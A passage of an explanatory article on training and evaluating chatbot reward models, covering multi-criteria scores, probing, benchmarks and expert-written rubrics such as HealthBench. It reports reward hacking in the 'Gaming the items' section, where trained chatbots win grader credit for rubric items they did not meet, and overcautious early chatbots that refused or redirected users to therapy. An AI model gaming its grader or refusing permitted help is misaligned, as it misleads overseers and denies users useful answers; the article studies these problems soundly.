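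The method is a variant of DPO. It takes the best $N$ sentences of the chosen reply and the worst $N$ of the rejected one, where $N$ is the number of sentences in the shorter reply, and matches them up:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log\sigma\big(\beta\, s^w_k\, \ell^w_k - \beta\, s^l_k\, \ell^l_k\big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the weighted average of a sentence's scores on the five criteria, with weights the developer picks, and $\ell_k$ is the log of how much more likely the sentence has become since training began. The sentence with the warning would get a large $s_k$ and a strong push, while a rambling sentence would get a weaker push or none.

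Omissions are harder to handle this way. Reply A's fault is a missing sentence, and each sentence it does contain may look fine. Completeness scores are meant to catch this, but they have to assign the fault to a sentence that isn't itself faulty.

The improvement from the extra criteria was small. On Arena-Hard, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares chatbots' answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 29.4% of the time after ordinary DPO, 29.8% with sentence scores for helpfulness alone, and 30.3% with all five criteria. The margin of error is about two points either way. The full method had a larger lead over DPO on a model with no earlier preference training, at 6.9% against 3.7%, but Li and colleagues didn't report a result for helpfulness alone on that model.

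### Looking inside a reward model

A single score might already reflect every criterion, making separate outputs unnecessary. To check, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze trained reward models and read their internal numbers. For each of six criteria, they trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from those numbers how people had rated a reply, for example as harmful or harmless. If the probe succeeds, the information is somewhere in the model. ArmoRM's regression layer works on the same principle.

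| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 70.9% | 74.5% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% |

No model ranked high on every criterion. The two models with the best results for correctness had the worst results for harm, and for the smaller of the two, the probe did little better than chance on harm. A developer who looked only at correctness would choose a reward model that barely distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones.

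Some of the other probe accuracies are less informative than they look. Several unrelated models have exactly 90.9% for complexity, which is what would happen if their probes always predicted the most common label. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, and the final layer may not use it to compute the score. Even so, when Huo and colleagues trained chatbots with ten different reward models, the correlation between probe accuracy and the chatbots' results was above 0.8 on every criterion.

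*reward-lens* (2026) examines where in the network a reward model's preference between two replies forms. In a single-score model from Skywork, the preference formed about 90% of the way through the layers, regardless of which quality differed between the replies. In ArmoRM, it formed earlier, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's multiple outputs, but it compared only one model of each type, so any other difference in their training could be responsible.

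### Results on harder benchmarks

Three newer tests have largely replaced RewardBench. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes RM-Bench as having 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad replies. A bad reply may contain only a one-word error, and a comparison counts as hard when the bad reply is longer or more heavily formatted than the good one. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 tasks, and in most of them the model must pick the best of four replies. JudgeBench tests whether a model can recognise the objectively correct answer.

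For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with one score and the scaled loss:

| Training data | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 91.0 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 92.1 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 86.5 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | 89.4 | 71.9 | 78.5 | 68.9 |

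The English model was biased toward longer replies. When both replies were short, it ranked the correct one higher 84.6% of the time, but lengthening the incorrect reply cut that to 59.8%. For the multilingual model, the same change lowered the figure only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The labels may explain some of this difference, since longer replies had less of an advantage in the multilingual part of the data than in the programming part. A model trained on all the data did worse on both benchmarks than models trained on either part alone. Annotators' habits had a larger effect here than any change of loss function had in the 2024 comparison.

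NVIDIA also trained *generative* reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. They reached 84.2 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench. Averaging the score over 32 attempts raised these results to 85.5 and 78.6. A single critique takes over 100 times as much computation as an ordinary score, which is a serious drawback when training a chatbot requires millions of scores.

By mid-2026, small one-score models had caught up with much of this. *Skill-RM* (2026), which presents a language-model judge that combines several kinds of criteria, includes these results:

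| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | One score | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | One score | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | One score | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5 27B | Generative | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

*Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that a single score is fundamentally limited because it can't shift its emphasis from one pair of replies to the next. In its tests, single-score models performed unevenly across RewardBench 2's six categories and lost a lot of accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. But an 8-billion-parameter single-score model averages 85.6 in the table, against 86.2 for a judge more than three times its size, so any such limit must be higher than most 2025 models suggested. Generative models may do better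 at larger sizes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that single-score models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative ones kept improving.

### Are the extra criteria worth collecting?

There is little evidence that collecting many criteria helps predict which reply people will prefer. The five HelpSteer2 ratings did no better than one, the gains from joint training may come partly from extra data, and the strongest small model in the 2026 comparison outputs a single score. A developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from recording how strong each preference is, which takes annotators a few seconds and raised the 2024 result by 1.2 points.

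However, these benchmarks are a poor test of the benefits of separate criteria. Most of their tasks have one reply that is simply better, so a model can do well without weighing clarity against safety. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how easily a developer can change the weights, find out why a reply scored badly, or set a limit on harm.

The case for a separate label is strongest for safety. A limit on harm requires one, annotators in Dai and colleagues' study agreed more closely when they judged safety separately, and the probes suggest that a reward model can be good at judging correctness but barely detect harm. The case is similar for contextual awareness in long conversations, though none of these models has an output for it. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed poorly on coherence and complexity, so for these criteria it would be more sensible to collect a few thousand ratings to diagnose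 faults than to rate every pair.

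## Can checklists written by experts replace the single label?

A low safety rating shows that a reply is bad, but it doesn't show what the reply should have included. Rubrics are more specific. For each conversation, an expert lists things that a reply should do or avoid and assigns points to each. A language model, the *grader*, then marks each item yes or no. Nobody has to compare two replies, and developers can score any number of new replies with the same rubric, so they can also use the scores as a reward in training.

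### Scoring the warfarin replies

A pharmacist might write these four items for turn 5. Suppose that Reply B warns of bleeding but doesn't name another painkiller:

| Item | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a direct answer in the first two sentences | +3 | 3 | 0 |
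| Says ibuprofen is fine without mentioning the warfarin | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | | −5 | 10 |

Rubrics differ in length, so the totals need a common scale. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, divides by the highest possible total, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for item $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the reply does what the item describes and 0 if it doesn't. The highest possible total is 18, so Reply A scores −0.28 and Reply B scores 0.56. HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations and sets the average to zero only if it is negative.

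Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) normalise scores differently in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They give a reply the points for every fault it avoids and divide its total by the sum of all points, ignoring minus signs. Reply A then gets 3/26, or 0.12, and Reply B gets 18/26, or 0.69. A blank reply would get 0.31 for avoiding the one fault on the list. It would score higher than Reply A under either formula, which seems right because giving no advice is better than giving dangerous advice.

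Rubrics also help when a grader reads carelessly. The first item mentions the warfarin, so a grader that pays little attention to turn 1 can still see that Reply A lacks the warning. Only the pharmacist has to connect the two turns, and only once. But if the pharmacist misses the connection, every reply gets the wrong score.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 checklist items written by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points and belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Context awareness includes using what the user has already said, adapting to their situation and asking for missing information. Most items apply to a single conversation, but 34 *consensus*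 items recur across many.

The benchmark is a weak test of memory over long conversations. Its conversations average 108 words, and a quarter of them have 18 words or fewer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the rubrics to Google's AI Overviews on 3,474 of the conversations, only 1,445 of which had more than one turn. Most of the benchmark's conversations are also synthetic, so they may lack the abrupt changes of topic that make a real patient's history easy to lose track of.

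Scores rose quickly. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o3 scored 59.8% and the thinking version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%.

### Do physicians agree about the items?

OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, by having 186 of the physicians judge whether replies met the consensus items. Usually two physicians judged the same reply on the same item. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of items as met, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Their actual agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

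That agreement is higher than among the clinicians who compared whole replies for Beikzadeh and colleagues. But the two groups judged different replies on different scales, so the difference only hints that narrow questions are easier to agree on.

OpenAI's own agreement figures, which it must have calculated differently, range from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. As a grader, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1, an average of how well it identifies met and unmet items, of 0.709, compared with about 0.44 for a grader that marked everything as met. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

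Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of item explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of disagreement to 2.55 times those for clear cases, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations could therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

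Developers who replace GPT-4.1 with a cheaper grader can get very different scores. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B gave one model 6.9 points more than OpenAI had reported, and a smaller Qwen model graded 16.3 points higher than OpenAI's grader did. Either difference is large enough to change a ranking if the ranked models are scored by different graders.

### Rubrics for other tasks and professions

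HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. At least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of the benchmark. People with PhDs, MBAs or equivalent experience wrote the rubrics for *ProfBench* (2025), which covers chemistry, physics, consulting and finance. Only 3.0% of the items concerned style. The best model at the time scored 65.9%. *PRBench* (2025) covers law and finance, and very high and very low weights are more common in its legal rubrics than in its financial ones.

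These projects also combine items into a score in different ways. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark for women's health, deducts 5 points for failing a safety item but only 1 for failing a formatting item. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 2,500 Chinese medical cases 30 items of equal weight. To avoid rewarding scattered successes, it gives credit only from the tenth item met onwards, so a reply that meets 16 items gets 7 of 21 possible points, or 33%, instead of 53%. But a reply that met every item except a warfarin warning would still get 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how dangerous an error is.

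*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest rule, under which a reply passes only if it meets every item. Its 452 spoken conversations have three to eight turns, and some test whether a model uses an earlier detail without a reminder, such as a nut allergy when the user asks for a dessert recipe. The best model met 82.5% of the items on average but passed only 54.7% of the conversations. Under this rule, Reply A would fail because it doesn't account for the warfarin, but Reply B would also fail because it starts slowly and doesn't name another painkiller.

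### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 replies, and GPT-4o mini's scores for them served as the reward. The researchers varied what the judge saw:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no judge | 20.4% |
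| Rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat plain ratings, but experts may not need to write them, because a model with access to a good answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the physicians'. Some of the advantage over plain ratings may come from the test, since HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing.

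*ClinAlign* (2026) provides more support for expert involvement. Automatically drafted rubrics raised a model's two HealthBench scores by 16.0 and 6.3 points, and physician-revised rubrics raised them by 17.7 and 10.4. But rubrics that a model derived from general health principles did at least as well, with gains of 19.2 and 10.5.

None of these comparisons includes preference labels. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer, by comparing checklists with reward models that had learned from preferences. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests and scored two replies to each. Another model then trained with DPO on the pairs with the clearest differences. For the alternatives, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model or ArmoRM picked the winners, or the same large Qwen model did so without a checklist:

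| How the winner was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

IFEval and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, which is what these checklists measure. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, training with Skywork's model worked much better than training with checklists. The gain over the judge without a checklist is the most useful result, because it shows that the list itself helped.

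The paper's title is therefore broader than its evidence. The researchers also removed conversations of more than two turns, and no expert wrote any of the checklists. None of these studies compared the two methods directly by having the same experts write checklists for some conversations and preference labels for others, at equal cost, and training a chatbot on each set.

### Who chooses the points?

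A rubric score is a weighted sum, like those in multi-criteria reward models, but an expert can choose new weights for every conversation. In the warfarin example, Reply A would win only if the direct answer were worth more than 18 points, and HealthBench allows at most 10. By choosing the weights, the pharmacist has settled the conflict between clarity and safety in advance, and anyone can see those weights in the rubric.

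Another author could assign the points differently. If the warning were worth 2 points and the direct answer 5, with no penalty for bad advice, Reply A would win by 5 to 2. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why one item is worth more points than another, and proposes deriving items from clinical guidelines. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each item, and it stays only if at least two want to keep it. Both methods reduce the influence of one person's taste. But a guideline on warfarin doesn't help decide how many points brevity is worth, and a vote to keep an item doesn't determine its weight.

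A shared rubric can also impose one group's priorities on another. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) applied HealthBench to Myna Bolo, a chatbot for sexual and reproductive health, and found a Western bias in the benchmark's assumptions about law, diet and the cost of care. The chatbot's users preferred brief next steps to detailed guidelines. The paper recommends adding regional checks to the benchmark. These would help with laws and prices, but developers would still need to ask users how much detail they want.

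Exact weights may matter less in training than this dispute suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. In their main comparison, they got the best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating, which let the judge decide how to weigh the items. In most conversations, a good reply probably meets most items, so it scores well whatever the weights. The weights matter when items conflict, but those cases can have little effect on an average over 1,000 conversations.

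### Gaming the items

During training, a chatbot can learn to get credit from the grader for checklist items it hasn't met. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the items their chatbot newly got credit for and used three stronger models to check them. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

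The most common mistake was to credit an item when the reply met only part of it. If one item required both a bleeding warning and a safer painkiller, a weak grader might accept Reply B's warning alone. Splitting the item in two, as in the pharmacist's rubric, makes this mistake less likely.

Using a stronger grader for medical training didn't solve the whole problem. Three judge models preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the *untrained* chatbot on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

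Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics rewarded too much and penalised too little. About 90% of the weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding faults. These rubrics were model-written. The ones physicians wrote for HealthBench were somewhat better balanced, with 76% for including something and 23% for avoiding faults. The judges without rubrics were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the untrained chatbot.

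There are several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random items at each training step so that the chatbot isn't trained against a fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. The developers of the checklist method noticed early on that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added to every list an item requiring a direct reply without irrelevant material.

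### Do longer replies score higher?

A longer reply has more chances to meet a checklist item. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers, and both models' scores rose with length.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) replies that graders reward coverage, not length. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875). This is a good defence of the graders, but it doesn't help a user who wanted a short answer, because a chatbot in training can still earn points by covering everything.

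HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts scores for length. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a reply loses about 2.9 percentage points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter replies gain at the same rate. At 3,000 characters, Reply B would fall only from 0.56 to 0.53, so the adjustment wouldn't make the dangerous reply win. Developers can also write length limits into the rubric, as in *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations.

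Replies can score lower when they are cut too short. In *MDIA* (2026), which tested a medical system on HealthBench Professional, replies under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, because the shortest ones dropped required content. But training on rubrics can shorten replies. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), it cut the average answer from 683 tokens (words or parts of words) to 425 with human-written rubrics, and to 364 with the paper's own.

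Experts' rubrics may require more than experts would write themselves. When physicians answered 285 of the ClinConsensus cases, their answers met only 34% of the rubric items, as graded by other physicians. The 11 models averaged between 40% and 52% on the full benchmark, although a language model graded those answers. For WHBench, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. A doctor may leave something out because the patient doesn't need it, and the answer would then lose points on a rubric that lists everything relevant.

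### What nobody wrote down

Suppose Reply B also suggested paracetamol, but at ten times the safe dose. It would gain 5 points and score 0.83, because the pharmacist's rubric has no item about the dose.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem by inserting one medical error at a time into o3's answers, using 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses and missed drug interactions. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample, and in 80% of their verdicts they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result on all three benchmarks was an unchanged score. If ties count as half, HealthBench's rubrics ranked the original answer higher 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. HealthBench Professional, which averages only about two items per question, was close to chance.

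The rubrics worked best on errors that a rubric writer could anticipate, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait. They did poorly on wrong doses, which all the reviewers considered important. Adding more items helps only if one of them covers the fact that is wrong, and nobody can list every possible wrong fact. The original answers may also have contained errors, but this matters less for ties between original and altered answers, since each altered answer had one known extra error.

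Farrow and colleagues tried two additions. With items that named each kind of error, the grader caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. The second addition was a system that checked claims against search results. Among 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this system caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, so a clinician would have to review them.

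An overall judgement can catch faults like the dangerous dose, so developers who train on rubrics should still collect overall judgements from experts who haven't seen the rubric items. If the chatbot's rubric score rises with training but these experts increasingly prefer the older version, the rubric is missing something, and developers can use the experts' explanations to write new items.

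## What happens to the other criteria when training favours one?

After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a chatbot on rubrics, its answers became more complete, but also less accurate and much wordier. Training on preference pairs can have similar side effects, as Anthropic found in 2022.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold conversations with chatbots. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness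 comparisons, typically about four per conversation. Workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Reward models trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Refusals probably explain a lot of this, because a refusal is often both the less harmful reply and the less helpful one. A model that has learned to reward refusals therefore prefers the wrong reply in many helpfulness comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues' later models, trained on the same data, scored close to chance, so the size of the conflict depends on the model and the test.

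Training on both datasets worked much better, especially for large models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, and can therefore apply a different standard to each.

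Many early versions of the chatbots overdid harmlessness and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, and it scores well on harmful requests.

Bai and colleagues partly blame their own data collection. Workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so the later turns came from conversations that had already turned harmful. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but there were few examples of how to reply well in such conversations, such as by explaining why a request is harmful and talking the person out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem. They advised other developers to have workers choose the better reply instead.

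The final chatbot was very helpful, and much less harmful than one trained on helpfulness alone. Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels of harmful replies with a written list of principles.

### Training for empathy alone

For their psychotherapy study, Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them, but respondents' average importance ratings for all five clinical criteria were between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5. A chatbot trained only for empathy would therefore neglect qualities that patients value almost as much. The survey didn't ask about safety.

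Simulated patients labelled the replies, not the survey respondents themselves. GPT-5 played 100 of the respondents, using their survey answers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote five replies to each of 2,379 Reddit posts, and 50 simulated patients ranked the replies on each criterion. The best and worst replies became a preference pair, and each criterion also had its own reward model.

Beikzadeh and colleagues then trained the Mistral model in five ways and compared the results with the untrained model and GPT-4o on 600 other posts. GPT-5 was again the judge, this time playing 50 different patients. These are average win rates against the other six models:

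| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| DPO on empathy | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| DPO on each criterion separately, then averaging the two models | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| DPO with both criteria in a joint loss | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Multi-objective DPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |

The model trained on empathy alone scored 16 points higher on empathy than the one trained with multi-objective DPO, but about 15 points lower on safety. Its safety win rate of 47.8% means that its replies won slightly fewer than half of their safety comparisons, not that half of them were unsafe. The untrained model ranked even lower on safety, so empathy training didn't make the chatbot more dangerous, but it missed most of the safety improvement that multi-objective training achieved.

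I would treat the exact figures with caution, because GPT-5 supplied both the training labels and the test verdicts. The 93.6% partly measures how well the chatbot learned to match GPT-5's labels for what patients find empathetic. The test posts also had no earlier turns, so they didn't test whether a chatbot remembers what was said before. The licensed clinicians, who often disagreed with one another, compared only the untrained model with a later version trained on six criteria, so they did not judge the trade-off in the table.

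### Adding a second criterion to DPO

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective DPO, which trains on preference pairs for one criterion and uses reward models for the others. With two criteria, the developer chooses weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1 and trains the chatbot to maximise $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for each criterion, with the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model.

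The same rearrangement as in ordinary DPO gives

$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 = \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \text{a term that depends only on the conversation}$$

Solving for $r_1$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for a pair in which $y_w$ won on criterion 1. The extra term cancels, as before. With $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the winner and the loser,

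$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_1}(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \underbrace{\frac{w_2}{w_1}\big(r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big)}_{\text{margin}}\Big)$$

The margin is how much better the winner is than the loser on criterion 2. If the winner is better, the margin is positive, and training has to raise the winner's probability further to reach a low loss. If the winner is worse, the margin is negative and the loss is low from the start, so training does less to raise the winner's probability.

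Suppose the warfarin replies are labelled for clarity and scored for safety by a reward model. Reply A is clearer according to 73% of annotators, but its safety score is two points below B's. Both weights are 1/2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are zero, so the formula's prediction depends only on the margin, which gives A an 88% chance of winning on clarity. That is higher than the true 73%, so training makes A less likely relative to B until the two figures match. By then, B's likelihood relative to A has increased 148-fold. DPO on the clarity labels alone would have increased A's likelihood relative to B about 22,000-fold.

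In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, this method did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a weighted reward, and took 4 hours of GPU time per chatbot instead of 13.8. Zhou and colleagues used automatic evaluators instead of people and didn't test the method on multi-turn conversations. They also acknowledge that people's preferences may not follow a weighted sum.

Adding criteria can reduce the safety gains from training. When Beikzadeh and colleagues trained a chatbot only on empathy and safety, it beat the untrained model on safety in 69.8% of comparisons. Versions trained on safety plus four or five other criteria had safety win rates of 51.8–53.7%, against 46.8% for the untrained model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Simulated patients still preferred the version trained on all six criteria in 74.1% of its comparisons on overall preference.

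The researchers think the training signal was spread over too many objectives. If six criteria shared the weight equally, safety's share would fall from 1/2 to 1/6. They also argue that including safety in the reward prevents a chatbot from pleasing patients at the expense of safety, but a weighted sum doesn't guarantee this. In the warfarin example, reply A is favoured again once safety has less than a third of the weight. A limit on harm, as in Safe RLHF, comes closer to what they describe.

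### Pareto fronts and averaged models

The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which no criterion can be improved without making another worse. Of the five training methods in the psychotherapy table, DPO on empathy and multi-objective DPO are on the front. The joint loss is also on it, but only because of a 0.1-point lead on safety that is too small to be meaningful. Averaging the two models is not on the front, because multi-objective DPO scored higher on both criteria.

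To choose a point on the front, a developer can train many chatbots with different weights for the criteria and compare them. *Weight averaging* is a cheaper method. "Weight" here means one of the billions of numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of a model for each reward, starting from the same model every time, and then average the copies number by number:

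$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full set of numbers in copy $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is that copy's share. The developer can change the shares after training, so two training runs are enough to produce a range of compromises.

A model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so averaging weights won't necessarily produce a working chatbot. Rame and colleagues argue that it works because copies of the same pretrained model stay close together during further training. It fails for models trained from scratch. By their standard, averaging succeeds if the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the copies' scores. For example, if one copy scores 5 for clarity and 2 for safety, and the other scores 3 and 5, an equal mixture should score at least 4 for clarity and 3.5 for safety. In two summarisation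 tests, averaging came about as close to the best results as training a separate model for every compromise.

Zhou and colleagues also found that multi-objective DPO beat averaging. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of merging models with three ways of mixing training data, and found that merging was better overall at balancing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The paper's own merging method, which filters out noisy changes before combining the models, beat data mixing by 2–5%. These results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding because the paper did not compare merging with multi-objective DPO.

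Weighted sums can also miss some replies on the front. Suppose Reply A scores 5 for clarity and 2 for safety, Reply B scores 3 and 5, and Reply C scores 4 and 3. None of them beats another on both criteria, so all three are on the front. Yet no choice of weights puts Reply C first. A developer who asks for the clearest reply with a safety score of at least 3 would get Reply C. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern on synthetic data. Existing methods missed the known front, while optimising one reward subject to a limit on the other came close to it.

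Nobody knows the true front for real chatbots. Rame and colleagues note that better data or a better algorithm could improve every result, so a measured front shows only what one training procedure achieves.

### Two ways to fail a reluctant client

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people with mixed feelings about a change such as drinking less. When a client defends their current habits, a counsellor can fail by *confrontation* (arguing or lecturing) or by *capitulation* (dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable). Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, tested whether training a chatbot to avoid one of these failures makes the other more likely.

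The study used 133 expert-annotated transcripts of counselling demonstrations, which contained 452 points at which a client argued against change. At each point, the chatbot was given up to 12 earlier turns and wrote the next reply. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 on two criteria. *Goal persistence* is whether the reply stays focused on the client's original goal, and *relational attunement* is whether it reflects the client's position and respects their right to decide. A confrontational reply is high on goal persistence and low on relational attunement, while a reply that gives in to the client is the reverse.

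The preference sets had the same pool of good replies but different rejected ones. One set rejected confrontation and the other rejected capitulation. The rejected replies had to include the model's own failures, because training against scripted failures alone didn't change how it wrote. After DPO, another LLM judge compared each trained model with its original version, so 50% means no change:

| Model | Own replies that confronted | Own replies that capitulated | Goal persistence after penalising confrontation | Attunement after penalising confrontation |
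|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 38% | 55% |

Penalising confrontation lowered goal persistence in all nine training runs across the three models, but only two of the models became more attuned. In one test, a client said they had five or six beers over an evening. The original Qwen3 replied that this can still be binge drinking, while the trained version told the client they had a good point.

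Penalising capitulation had little effect, probably because the models already rarely capitulated. The test was also weak for two of the models, because Chen and colleagues could find only 20 and 47 training pairs for them.

On Qwen3, they also tried two methods without rejected replies, and a training set that rejected both failures equally:

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Goal persistence | Attunement |
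|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 45% | 81% |
| Imitating the good replies | 35% | 52% |
| DPO, rejecting capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| DPO, rejecting both | 42% | 58% |
| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 40% | 61% |

The prompt told the model to reflect the client's position without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. It produced by far the largest gain in attunement. Its result for goal persistence, 45%, was not significantly below 50%, but the margin of error runs from 37% to 53%, so a small loss in goal persistence is still possible.

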